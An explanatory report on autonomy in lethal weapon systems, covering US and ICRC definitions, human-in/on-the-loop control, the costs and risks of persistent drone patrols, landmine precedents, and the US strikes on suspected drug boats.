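# Autonomy in Lethal Military Systems: Human Control, Continuous Presence and the Speed of Operations

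## What do autonomy, supervision and tempo mean in a weapon system?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has switched it on, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies have had such weapons for more than forty years. The best known is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. It entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it, according to Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Weapons of this kind have mostly fired at missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Armed forces are now developing uncrewed aircraft, boats and munitions that can wait in an area and strike a wider range of targets when they appear. Most of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns how much of the decision to use force a person still makes.

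### The steps of an attack

Soldiers divide an attack into the steps of a targeting cycle: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The NATO version that Sari describes adds "exploit", which means gathering intelligence from the result. Suppose a drone is patrolling a strait and a boat comes into view.

| Step | What has to happen | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Notice that something is out there among the waves | Sweep radar and camera images and flag anything that is not sea |
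| Fix | Work out where the boat is and what it is | Compare its shape, speed and radio signals with a library of vessels |
| Track | Keep hold of the boat as it moves, without confusing it with the fishing boat alongside | Follow it from image to image and steer the camera |
| Target | Decide whether to attack, on whose authority, with which weapon and at what risk to others | Check the boat against a description of permitted targets, rank it, propose a weapon |
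| Engage | Fire | Choose the moment, release the weapon and guide it |
| Assess | Look at the result, then stop or fire again | Compare images from before and after |

A navy can automate the step in any one of these rows and leave the rest to people. A drone that finds, fixes and tracks by itself but waits for an officer at the "target" step is highly automated but not an autonomous weapon, whereas a much cruder device that fires at any engine-sized source of heat is autonomous. Sari argues that militaries could in principle automate each activity and already use software at every stage, though no existing system automates the whole selection process. Some of the work, such as judging whether a piece of intelligence is credible, is hard to automate because it does not reduce easily to a formula.

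The "target" step can take a very long time. When a staff has time, it moves a candidate target through a series of lists, with intelligence checks, a legal review and a ranking against other candidates. NATO calls this deliberate targeting. Nobody planned for the boat in the strait, so it falls under dynamic targeting, in which people apply much the same criteria more quickly and less formally.

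This makes the word "select" ambiguous. An officer who orders the drone to attack armed speedboats has chosen a category, and the drone then picks out a particular boat. Sari shows that there is no settled answer to whether the officer or the drone selected the target, though on either reading people did part of the selecting. The usual assumption is that autonomous weapons compare what their sensors pick up with a target profile, the sensor pattern or description that their users have told them to treat as a target, and do not make up their own lists of enemies.

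### Three categories in US policy

Much of the public debate borrows its terms from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US directive on autonomy in weapon systems. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, but the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

The directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems are a subset of these, designed so that the operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions. In the Pentagon's usage, a supervised weapon is still fully autonomous, though people often take supervision to be the opposite of autonomy.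 The weapon chooses the targets, and the supervisor can veto them.

A semi-autonomous weapon system, by contrast, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may do nearly everything else itself. The Pentagon permits it to acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and home in. A weapon can therefore be extremely sophisticated and still count as semi-autonomous, as long as an operator selects its targets.

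Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous therefore depends partly on the meaning of "specific target group", which covers a particular flotilla of enemy vessels but not a type of vessel. If the officer watching the strait marks three boats travelling together, the drone that attacks them is semi-autonomous. If the officer tells it to attack any boat of a certain model, the same drone is acting as an autonomous weapon, even though a person gave the order and described the target.

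### The Red Cross definition

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants new binding rules on autonomous weapons. Its basic definition of them is now almost the same as the Pentagon's. The ICRC (2026) describes weapons that, "once activated", can choose one or more targets and use force against them without further human involvement.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains that after a person activates an autonomous weapon, information from the surroundings triggers the force. Sensors measure heat, shape, speed, weight or radio signals, and the weapon fires when the readings fit a generalised target profile. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, or when, or where. Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, said in a speech that Defense One (2021) reported that these weapons "fire themselves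 when triggered by their environment, not by the user".

The ICRC classifies weapons by how they work, so it counts mines as autonomous weapons, though unsophisticated ones. The Pentagon excludes mines from its directive. The ICRC does not require an autonomous weapon to contain artificial intelligence. Both institutions hold that a weapon does not become autonomous merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that a person has already defined.

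### In, on and out of the loop

Journalists, academics and many officers prefer to say that a person is in, on or out of the loop. A person in the loop must approve each engagement. A person on the loop watches and can stop the weapon. When people are out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones.

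The term "semi-autonomous" only roughly matches "human in the loop". An officer who marks a flotilla has approved a group, and a semi-autonomous weapon may then choose when to fire each shot, which is looser than approval of every engagement. The phrase "human in the loop" is also unofficial. Before the 2023 revision, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that it had never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 text does not contain it either.

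A bigger problem is that these labels describe a situation, but people attach them to a weapon. The same weapon can fit different labels in different situations.

A weapon's classification can change because somebody changes its settings or its orders. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, able to carry out a whole mission while a person supervises. Yet according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator still had to make the final call to engage or abort, which puts that person in the loop. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by what the weapon can do and a semi-autonomous one by what its users intend, so a drone that could choose its own targets, but whose owners forbid it to, seems to fit both definitions. The Pentagon partly resolves this overlap by treating a weapon with both autonomous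 and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous when officials decide whether to approve it.

Supervision also depends on the data link. The officer supervising the drone over the strait can stop an attack only while the signal gets through. If an enemy jams it, the drone will fly home, carry on against the boat the officer chose, or keep searching for targets to attack, depending on its design. In the last case, the officer goes from on the loop to out of it in mid-flight, without anyone changing a setting. The older version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not pick new targets after losing contact. The 2023 version has no such clause, although it does call for weapons to break off, or ask for more input, when they cannot finish an engagement within the time and area their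 commanders intended.

An operator's control also depends on the time available. A stop button gives an operator real control over an attack on a slow boat that takes ten minutes to develop, but when a missile is seconds from impact, the engagement may be over before the operator has taken in the screen. On a strict reading, the Pentagon's definition already covers this, since a supervisor must be able to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, and a weapon that never leaves enough time to do so would not count as supervised.

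### Three familiar weapons

A fire-and-forget homing missile steers itself to its target after launch, and some versions switch on their seeker, the sensor in the nose, only well into the flight. The Pentagon classes these missiles as semi-autonomous only if the crew follows procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the targets the crew selected. The classification therefore depends partly on how people use the missile. Firing it towards a crowded stretch of sea to hit whatever it finds there would not meet the condition, because the missile would select the target instead of the crew.

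According to Sari, Phalanx, a ship's close-in gun, can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage threats, then check whether the target has been destroyed, all without operator input during the engagement. When a sailor at the console can halt it, the gun fits the Pentagon's operator-supervised category and the sailor is "on the loop". The ICRC also classes close-in guns as autonomous or as having autonomous modes, and observes that a human operator supervises almost all present-day autonomous weapons in real time.

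Loitering munitions fly over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. They have no single place in the scheme because the term describes how they fly and doesn't specify who chooses their targets. Operators largely piloted earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 and gave up control only for the final dive, so those versions belong with homing missiles. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for and destroys enemy radars on its own. Just Security considers it arguably an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. The ICRC accordingly says that only "certain" loitering munitions are autonomous.

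### Weapons that choose and software that proposes

Much of the artificial intelligence now used in targeting is in decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks targets for people to approve, rather than in weapons. Israel's Habsora is one example. According to the reports that Sari draws on, it cross-references telephone, image and location data, for instance to check that a suspicious phone number is at a particular address, and then alerts an analyst. The US Project Maven uses image recognition to detect and classify objects in drone video and satellite images.

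Sari distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by their physical effect. An autonomous weapon applies force itself, so the law governing weapons applies to it. A decision-support system produces an assessment or a recommendation, and at least one human decision comes between that output and any use of force. In the strait example, software ashore that rates the boat as a likely smuggler is decision support. If the navy connects that rating to the drone's release mechanism and removes the officer, the combined system is an autonomous weapon, even if the recognition software is unchanged.

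Sari notes that some tools leave the operator's choice open, while others may reduce it to confirming what the machine has proposed. CSIS's 2026 paper *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues that software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. This argument has some merit, because an officer who approves a long list at speed may contribute very little. But the older distinction is worth keeping, because an officer who approves badly can be given more time, better information or fewer targets, whereas an autonomous weapon has no approval step to improve.

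### Interdiction, tempo and persistence

Interdiction means stopping people, vehicles or goods in transit by boarding, disabling, diverting or destroying them. Either sinking the boat in the strait or turning it back would be interdiction.

Operational tempo is the rate at which a force can decide and act, relative to its opponent's. The comparison is essential because taking ten minutes to approve a shot is fast enough against a smuggler who needs three hours to reach land, but far too slow against a missile.

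Persistence is staying over or in an area continuously, so that a force can watch or engage a target whenever it appears. Brandi Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that one task of the new US headquarters for uncrewed forces, due to reach initial capability by October 2027, is to "deliver persistent combat power". Persistence also complicates the phrase "once activated", which the Pentagon and the ICRC both use. A homing missile hits or misses soon after launch, while a drone on patrol may stay activated long after the person who sent it has gone off shift.

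## How does continuous presence differ from an occasional strike?

In an intermittent strike, analysts find a target such as a boat or a warehouse, a commander orders an attack on it, and the aircraft returns to base afterwards. A persistent force arrives before anyone knows what it will attack, and it stays. This difference affects which targets the force can catch, what the operation costs, what the commander decides, and how much time passes between that decision and the weapon firing.

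### Coverage

Suppose the boat in the strait needs three hours to reach land, and the navy sends one aircraft a day, which spends four hours overhead. Smugglers who know the timetable will cross during the other twenty hours. If they don't know it and leave at random, their crossing will overlap with the patrol only about 29% of the time, because they would have to leave within a seven-hour window, between three hours before the aircraft arrives and the end of its four-hour patrol. A continuous patrol leaves no gap for smugglers to wait for.

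Some targets appear for much less than three hours. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016) describes an old trick in which air-defence crews switch on a radar for a few seconds, then turn it off before an approaching aircraft can locate it for a radar-hunting missile. The trick works less well against a weapon that is already circling overhead. Janes, the defence publisher, quotes an Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) executive as saying that the company designed its Mini Harpy for targets that "'blink' for a few seconds at a time". The weapon loiters until the radar comes on and then attacks within seconds.

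Presence may also have an effect when nobody fires. In *Persistence in Airpower*, Jackson (2024), a US Air Force officer, ranks staying power as the most important attribute of large drones, above weapons and cameras. He cites General Kenneth McKenzie, then the commander of US forces in the Middle East, who told Congress in 2021 that constant watching by MQ-9 Reaper drones had deterred Iran and potentially thwarted several imminent attacks. This is weak evidence because nobody can count attacks that did not happen, but the reasoning is plausible.

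Coverage is never perfect. Jackson acknowledges that bad weather and maintenance interrupt patrols. An aircraft that holds one station can monitor only the area within range of its sensors, so watching a whole strait may take several stations.

### What it costs to hold one station

Every aircraft has to fly out, fly back and spend time on the ground before it can go again. The number that a force needs to keep one aircraft always in place is:

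**aircraft needed = (flight time + turnaround) / time on station**

The top line is one full cycle, from one take-off to the next, and the bottom line is the time spent on station. For example, a drone that can fly for 24 hours from a base three hours away spends six hours in transit and 18 on station. If the ground crew needs 12 hours to prepare it for the next flight, the cycle lasts 36 hours, so two aircraft are enough (36 / 18 = 2). While one spends its 18 hours on station, the other has exactly enough time to fly home (3 hours), be prepared for its next flight (12) and fly out again (3).

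That schedule has no slack. One faulty engine would open a gap in coverage, so a real squadron would keep a spare aircraft. If the base were six hours away instead of three, time on station would fall to 12 hours and the force would need three aircraft.

A crewed aircraft does worse, though by less than one might expect. Fear of Landing's *Greg Bagwell on Scheduling a Combat Air Patrol* (2025) reproduces a worked example by Bagwell, a retired Royal Air Force commander, using the P-8 Poseidon, a maritime patrol aircraft based on the Boeing 737. Each aircraft flies for eight hours, including two hours of travel each way, and then spends four hours on the ground. It is therefore on patrol for four hours in every twelve, so the formula gives 12 / 4 = 3 aircraft, and Bagwell would want a fourth in reserve. In his example, the limit is trained crews rather than aircraft, because people cannot fly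 eight-hour missions back to back. He thinks sustaining the patrol would probably take six crews, or 54 people, since a P-8 typically carries nine.

A drone has no crew on board to tire, but it still needs people to operate and maintain it. According to CSIS's 2021 paper *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, which the Reaper's manufacturer, General Atomics, helped to fund, one round-the-clock patrol by Reapers or their predecessors, the Predators, takes four aircraft and about 108 people. About 49 of them work at the control station, often in the United States, and 59 at the forward base. Ten pilots and ten sensor operators take turns at the controls, and another three of each handle take-offs and landings. More than half of the 108 are maintainers.

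Drones save a modest amount of money compared with crewed aircraft. According to the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) study *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, has recurring costs per flying hour 38% below those of the crewed P-8. Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft* (2021) gives the figures as about $18,700 for the RQ-4 and $29,900 for the P-8. The gap shrinks to 17% once the CBO adds the purchase price, because it expects each drone to have a shorter life. Between 1994 and 2019 the RQ-4 fleet lost 23 aircraft per million flying hours, whereas the Navy had not lost any P-8s.

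Commanders then used the savings to fly more. Predators and Reapers flew 385,000 hours in fiscal year 2017, roughly six times as many as all the Air Force's crewed surveillance aircraft combined, according to CSIS. The crewed U-2 spy plane still flew about as much as it had before the Air Force had many uncrewed Global Hawks. Once commanders could watch one place continuously, they seem to have wanted to watch others too.

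People usually justify autonomous weapons by speed, but staffing gives forces another reason to automate. Even a slow patrol over an empty sea needs operators, who are expensive and scarce. CSIS recommends that one operator control several aircraft where possible, though how many a person can properly supervise is a separate problem.

### From one order to a standing authorisation

An order for an occasional strike covers one target, but during a patrol targets appear without warning.

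A military that maintains a continuous presence can keep somebody available to judge each target as it appears. The United States has done this with its armed drones, and an essay from the Hoover Institution stresses that an authorised person must decide in real time whether to fire. Alternatively, the military can issue a standing authorisation, which is advance permission to engage whatever meets set conditions within a set area and time. In a strait, for example, the authorisation might cover any armed speedboat of a certain model north of a certain line until Friday.

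In *Intervention and the Looming Choices of Autonomous Warfighting*, Hurst (2016), a US Army reserve officer, imagined commanders drawing boxes on a map within which drones would classify everyone as friendly or hostile. He compared the boxes to the fire-control measures that US forces already use. He also expected teams of robots to cover for each other while some recharged. An order could therefore stay in force after the first drones had left to recharge, and the drone that fires may have taken off days after the officer signed the order.

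An officer who signs a standing authorisation still makes a decision, but it covers what *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) calls "a general class of targets over a wide area". The officer has to estimate what else will pass through the strait that week and how much of it will look like the target, and decide how many mistakes are acceptable, whereas ordering a single strike requires judging whether one particular boat is a proper target.

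The pressure to let weapons fire without human approval comes from the cost of staffing, from enemies who jam the data link, and from targets that disappear before an operator can react. Continuous presence does not by itself require this change, since Reaper drones have for years stayed over their targets with a person approving the shots.

### Fifty boats among five thousand

Suppose a drone watches a strait for a month and sees 5,000 boats, of which 50 carry drugs. Its software correctly flags 90% of the boats carrying drugs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

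| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying drugs | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not carrying drugs | about 50 | about 4,900 | 4,950 |

More than half of the boats the software flags are innocent, even though it correctly clears 99% of innocent boats. There are 99 innocent boats for every smuggler, so wrongly flagging 1% of them produces about one false alarm per smuggler.

The same software could instead check the target of a single strike cued by specific intelligence. If informants name particular boats and are right four times out of five, 80 of every 100 boats they name carry drugs, and the software flags 72 of those. It also flags an average of 0.2 of the other 20, or about one false alarm for every 360 correct flags. False alarms make up a smaller share of the flags because the informants narrowed down the boats before the software checked them, not because the software improved.

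That second calculation is somewhat too optimistic, because it assumes that the informants and the software make unrelated mistakes. For example, a fishing boat with extra fuel drums on deck might fool both.

The first calculation also shows that engineers should focus on reducing false alarms. Catching every smuggler would raise the true alarms only from 45 to 50 and leave the number of false ones unchanged. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave 45 true alarms and about five false ones. The acceptable rate also depends on what the navy does with flagged boats. If it boards them all, about fifty innocent crews lose part of a day. If it destroys them, as US forces have done with suspected drug boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, the same false-alarm rate would kill innocent people.

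### The hours between the order and the shot

Scharre and Horowitz compare two weapons that destroy radars. The HARM, an American missile that a pilot fires at a particular radar, can fly for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy, which has to find a radar itself, can fly for at least 2.7 hours, and a newer version can fly for nine hours, according to StrategyPage.

In nine hours, the radar's crew may surrender, the two sides may agree a ceasefire, or an ambulance may park next to the radar van. None of this changes the radio signal that the weapon searches for, so the target still fits the profile even though the reason for attacking it has gone. In the strait, smugglers might land their cargo and return with passengers in the same boat.

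Scharre and Horowitz note that some cruise missiles take several hours to arrive, and that the people who launched them may have no live view of the target by then. But those people know where the missile is going and can consider who is likely to be there. With a loitering weapon, they are uncertain about both when and where it will strike. At its top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, a Harpy could be hundreds of kilometres from its launcher when it dives. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, links longer operation over larger areas with concerns about human control and predictability.

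A commander can reduce the problem by limiting how long the authorisation lasts or by requiring someone to renew it. Lawyers have not settled whether an order given hours earlier is still a lawful decision.

### Mines, CAPTOR and Harpy

Armed forces have long used persistent weapons, the simplest of which is the landmine. In the station formula, a mine has no transit or turnaround time, so one mine can hold its position for years without a crew. The soldier who lays it gives standing authorisation for it to explode under whoever sets it off.

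Scharre and Horowitz explain that discussions of autonomous weapons usually leave mines out because mines are simple enough to be predictable, they do not move, and the people who laid them know at least which area they are in. This distinction is fair only while somebody remembers the area and controls it. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. In Norwegian People's Aid's earlier, preliminary count for the same year, over 90% of the casualties were civilians.

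The US Navy's CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", was more selective. Aircraft or submarines laid it in deep water, where it floated on a cable above its anchor and listened. According to Military Periscope, it carried a threat analyser and a library of acoustic signatures, in effect an early target profile. *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*, published by the association of US Navy patrol squadron VP-4, reports that the mine could tell submarines from surface ships by sound. When an enemy submarine came close, the capsule released a torpedo to chase it. The torpedo attacked only submerged targets. Because the torpedo moves, Scharre and Horowitz consider such mines arguably closer to loitering munitions than to ordinary mines. The Navy has retired CAPTOR, but Janes' *General Dynamics Mission Systems to prototype Hammerhead encapsulated mine* describes a planned replacement built around a newer torpedo.

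Harpy is the nearest precedent for an armed drone that selects its own targets. IAI's *HARPY NG* (2025), a sales brochure, still advertises it as "fully autonomous". IAI also says on its website that users can launch it without knowing where the target is. Israel has sold Harpy to China, India, South Korea and Turkey.

For years, hardly anyone copied Harpy. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found it odd that Harpy was then the only weapon of its type in use, since the technology was neither sophisticated nor new (CNAS, 2014). The United States had fielded a loitering anti-ship missile in the 1980s and withdrawn it in the 1990s, and it never deployed two other designs, one to attack tanks and one to attack radars. Part of the reason may be that a weapon launched without a known target may find nothing to hit and be wasted.

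IAI later offered more human control. FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD* describes Harop, Harpy's larger successor, which has a camera and a satellite link so that an operator can select targets throughout a six-hour flight. This is decent evidence that a weapon can have long endurance without autonomous targeting, but it does not prove that the operator exercises much judgment. *Loitering Munitions Unpredictability* argues that automation in loitering munitions already appears to have reduced the quality of human control over specific targeting decisions, even where people release the weapon.

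Almost everything that fits the target profile of CAPTOR or Harpy is military, because few civilians own submarines or air-defence radars. *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting*, from CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy, similarly notes that light traffic underwater keeps the risk to bystanders relatively low. A drone over the strait would lack this advantage, because smugglers, fishermen, ferry operators and tourists all use speedboats. The older weapons are therefore good evidence that machines can wait and strike by themselves, but not that they can do so safely among civilians.

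### Which limits on mines carry over?

Governments have tried both to restrict landmines and to ban them. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, contains the restrictions. The United Nations' treaty record, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*, lists 107 parties. The protocol covers mines on land but not anti-ship mines at sea. It defines a mine as a munition placed on or near the ground or another surface, which does not fit a weapon in flight. The protocol is therefore only a model for drones, and some parts of it suit them better than others.

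| Limit | What the protocol requires | Would it work for a persistent drone or boat? |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | No more than 10% of scattered anti-personnel mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still function after 120 | Yes, but the authorisation must expire too, because replacement aircraft can prolong a patrol indefinitely |
| Recording | Forces must record the place, type, number and date of laying | Yes, with the patrol area, hours and target profile in place of a fixed position |
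| Marking and fencing | Hand-laid anti-personnel mines that do not meet the expiry standard must lie inside a marked and protected area | Hardly. A government can announce a danger zone, but fishermen may have to cross it |
| Monitoring | Military personnel must watch that marked area to keep civilians out | Yes, while the data link works, and a person can recall a drone |
| Clearance | The parties must clear or otherwise secure their mines once hostilities end | Mostly, because a drone can fly home, though some will crash or sink with live warheads |

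The expiry rule for mines requires two mechanisms because engineers expect the first to fail sometimes. A self-destruct mechanism blows up the mine, and a backup makes it harmless when a component such as the battery runs out. If an army scatters 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may remain after one month, but no more than ten should still work after four months. A drone's fuel supply sets a similar limit without anyone having to design one. Solar-powered boats and dormant sea mines have no such limit, so designers would have to add one.

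The protocol also allows certain directional mines outside a fenced area for up to 72 hours if they are right beside the unit that laid them and soldiers watch the area to keep civilians out. This is a useful precedent for autonomous weapons because it allows supervision to replace a fence, but only at close range and for a short time.

Many states thought restrictions on anti-personnel mines were inadequate and banned the weapons in the Ottawa treaty of 1997. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) counted 166 parties. Support has since weakened where governments most fear invasion. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left, according to Global Rift, with Poland's withdrawal taking effect in February 2026. The United States never joined and is loosening its own rules. Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon* reports that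 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wants to lift geographic limits on the use of mines. His December 2025 Department of War memo rescinded the 2023 policy and ordered officials to recommend a new one within 90 days. Persistent weapons that need few people appeal to governments that expect to be outnumbered, and a treaty may not be enough to stop those governments from using them.

### Does watching for longer prevent mistakes?

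Supporters of armed drones argue that persistence makes force more careful. A pilot in a fast jet has minutes, whereas a drone crew can watch a house for weeks, learn who lives there, and wait until the target is alone. The Hoover Institution essay argues that long loitering permits a far more considered decision than most weapons do, and that the fair comparison is with other kinds of force, such as the Pakistani army's artillery barrages, rather than with no force at all. A good example is the strike that killed the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri on 31 July 2022. *Managing the Terrorism Threat with Drones* (Zimmerman, 2023) recounts that the missile hit him on a balcony in central Kabul and harmed no bystanders.

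The arithmetic can also support this view. If the drone followed each of the 95 flagged boats, it could apply a second test, just as accurate as the first but based on different evidence. About 40 of the 45 smugglers would be flagged again, while the false alarms that persistence created would fall from roughly 50 to fewer than one.

Longer observation helps only if it produces different evidence. If the fuel drums on deck triggered the first alarm, they will still be there at midnight, and after ten more hours of looking at them the watchers will be more confident even though they have learned nothing new.

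Something like this happened in Kabul on 29 August 2021, eleven months before the Zawahiri strike, when US drones followed a white Toyota for about eight hours. The people watching believed the driver was preparing a bomb for the Islamic State, and they took his stops and the containers he loaded as confirmation. He worked for an aid organisation, and the containers most likely held water. The strike on the car killed ten civilians, seven of them children. General McKenzie, who had praised the Reaper's constant presence to Congress that April, publicly accepted that the strike was a mistake. The Air Force's inspector general named confirmation bias among the causes.

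Two strikes are too few to establish an error rate, but they do show that hours of observation help little if the starting assumption is wrong and nobody is trying to disprove it. Even the Hoover essay treats the drone as the last step in a long chain of intelligence, and it credits much of the American success in Pakistan to the CIA's informants on the ground. Zimmerman also says the risk to civilians is lower only if the targeting information is reliable.

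Forces that watch an area for a long time are also tempted to attack people they could not otherwise have targeted. The United States attacked unidentified people because their behaviour fitted a pattern, in what officials called "signature" strikes. Zimmerman dates the first to Pakistan in 2008 and says that the practice has largely ended. Such a pattern is effectively a target profile, although people rather than machines applied it, and forces can compile one only by watching a population for a long time.

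Each additional day overhead also gives the watchers another chance to misjudge the same person. Suppose a fisherman crosses the strait on 20 days in a month, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time. His chance of at least one false alarm that month is about 18%, whereas a single strike elsewhere would not have put him at risk.

Continuous presence also affects people who are never attacked. The most detailed early account is *Living Under Drones* (2012), by law clinics at Stanford and New York University, which drew on more than 130 interviews with victims, witnesses and experts about the US campaign in north-west Pakistan. Residents described drones overhead day and night, constant fear, and sleeplessness. Some kept their children home from school. Some avoided funerals and other gatherings because they thought a group might look suspicious from the air, and they had no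 way to find out what the drone operators considered suspicious. The interviewees were not a random sample, and organisations opposed to the strikes had helped to initiate the research and arrange interviews. The region was also suffering from the Taliban and the Pakistani army, so it is hard to say how much of the distress came from the drones alone, but the changes in behaviour are difficult to attribute to anything else.

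## What do the US boat strikes and drone patrols show about interdiction?

The United States uses both occasional strikes and continuous surveillance against drug smugglers in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. Since September 2025, its armed forces have blown up suspected smuggling boats. In the same waters, uncrewed boats and aircraft, some of which keep watch for months, look for suspicious vessels for people to board. US Southern Command (SOUTHCOM), which runs American military operations in Latin America and the Caribbean, is involved in both. These operations allow only a rough comparison of the two methods, because nobody assigned boats to them at random, but few other places allow any comparison.

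### How the strikes work

The first strike, on 2 September 2025, killed 11 people, according to President Trump. In November, Defence Secretary Hegseth announced the campaign as Operation Southern Spear. The Navy had introduced that name in January 2025 for a different mission, which used robotic boats and aircraft to watch the region.

SOUTHCOM has explained very little about how it chooses which boats to strike. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) quotes its statement on a strike of 30 November: "Confirmed intelligence revealed the vessel's active involvement in narco-trafficking." Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026) quotes the same sentence from SOUTHCOM's announcement of another strike six days later. Both statements described a fast open boat, a "go-fast", on an established trafficking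 route. After the November strike, SOUTHCOM did not name the six dead, give their nationality or say exactly where they died.

The selection of a target therefore seems to rest on the boat's route and on intelligence about that boat. The route is weak evidence, since fishermen and traders cross the same sea, so the selection depends almost entirely on the intelligence. The Associated Press reports that the administration has offered little evidence for its claims about the people it has killed.

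A person orders each strike. Announcements in late 2025 attributed the orders to Hegseth, and recent ones attribute them to SOUTHCOM, which General Francis Donovan of the Marine Corps has commanded since February 2026. Joint Task Force Western Hemisphere carries out the attacks. This fits the pattern of the intermittent strike, in which each order covers one boat. The US government has not described any standing authorisation to sink any boat that meets a set of conditions.

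### How many strikes, and how many dead?

The published totals are hard to reconcile. *US Navy, Saildrone to use unmanned systems in expanded counternarcotics role* (Barrett, 2026) reported 66 strikes and at least 196 deaths by 22 June. Two months later, The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Southern Command Completes 68th Lethal Drug Boat Strike* gave an estimated death toll of 227. The latest count, in CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026), is at least 248.

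| Up to | Strikes disclosed | Deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2026 | 66 | At least 196 | Barrett |
| Late August | 68 | About 227 | The Maritime Executive |
| 30 November | 73 | At least 246 (AP) or 249 (UPI) | Inquisitr |
| 5 December | 74, if the military announced every strike | At least 248 | CBS News |

The first two rows differ by two strikes and 31 deaths. The second of those strikes killed four people, so the other would have had to kill 27, which is hard to believe of a smuggling boat when the average strike has killed three or four. The later rows are much more consistent, with five strikes and 19 deaths between late August and the end of November. The June figure most likely came from a tally with stricter rules, which might, for example, have left out people who went into the water and whom rescuers never found. This is a guess, since neither outlet gave its counting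 rules. Even on 30 November, two news agencies' figures differed by three.

The military disclosed a strike every four or five days up to 22 June, and about one every three weeks since then. The slowdown could mean that fewer boats are crossing, that smugglers are hiding better or that commanders are ordering fewer attacks. In any of these cases, approving strikes is not a bottleneck, because a headquarters that orders one strike every four days at its busiest has plenty of time for an officer to review each one.

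### Boats that stay out for months

The best-documented persistent patrols use the Voyager, a 33-foot uncrewed vessel made by the Californian company Saildrone. Barrett reports that Saildrone's vessels have worked with the US Navy in the region since 2023, supporting the Fourth Fleet and Joint Interagency Task Force South, which coordinates the hunt for smugglers. A Voyager can stay on station for months and is built to watch above and below the surface. Saildrone calls the fleet "both a deterrent and an alarm".

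In 2026 a Saildrone Voyager helped the Navy intercept a shipment of cocaine valued at more than $81 million. The Navy then gave Saildrone a $16.3 million order to keep the fleet working in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. Comparing the order with the seizure, which was worth about five times as much, overstates the value of the patrols, because the $81 million is an estimate of what the smugglers lost and not of what the public gained. Saildrone also did not say in its announcement whether the Voyager found a boat that nobody knew about or confirmed the position of one that an informant had already reported. Only finding an unknown boat would be good evidence that a continuous watch catches smugglers whom other methods miss.

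On 21 April, SOUTHCOM announced the SOUTHCOM Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to use "autonomous, semi-autonomous, and unmanned" systems against cartels and in disaster relief (SOUTHCOM, 2026). It is separate from the Pentagon-wide command with a similar name that Hegseth unveiled five months later, described in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). In October, *U.S. Deploys Cutting-Edge AI Drones and Autonomous Vehicles at Guantanamo Bay* (Rojas, 2026) reported that SOUTHCOM had made the US naval base in Cuba the command's first centre for training and mission support. Teams will train and test systems there, according to *El Comando Sur despliega los primeros sistemas de guerra autónoma* (Sardi).

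SOUTHCOM's pictures from Guantanamo show the Corsair, an uncrewed boat made by the Texan company Saronic. According to Rojas, it is 7.3 metres long, carries up to 450 kilograms and can travel at more than 35 knots. At that speed it could follow a moderately fast boat, whereas the Voyager mostly has to wait for boats to pass. The Corsair's sensors include a 360-degree camera, radar and equipment for intercepting communications.

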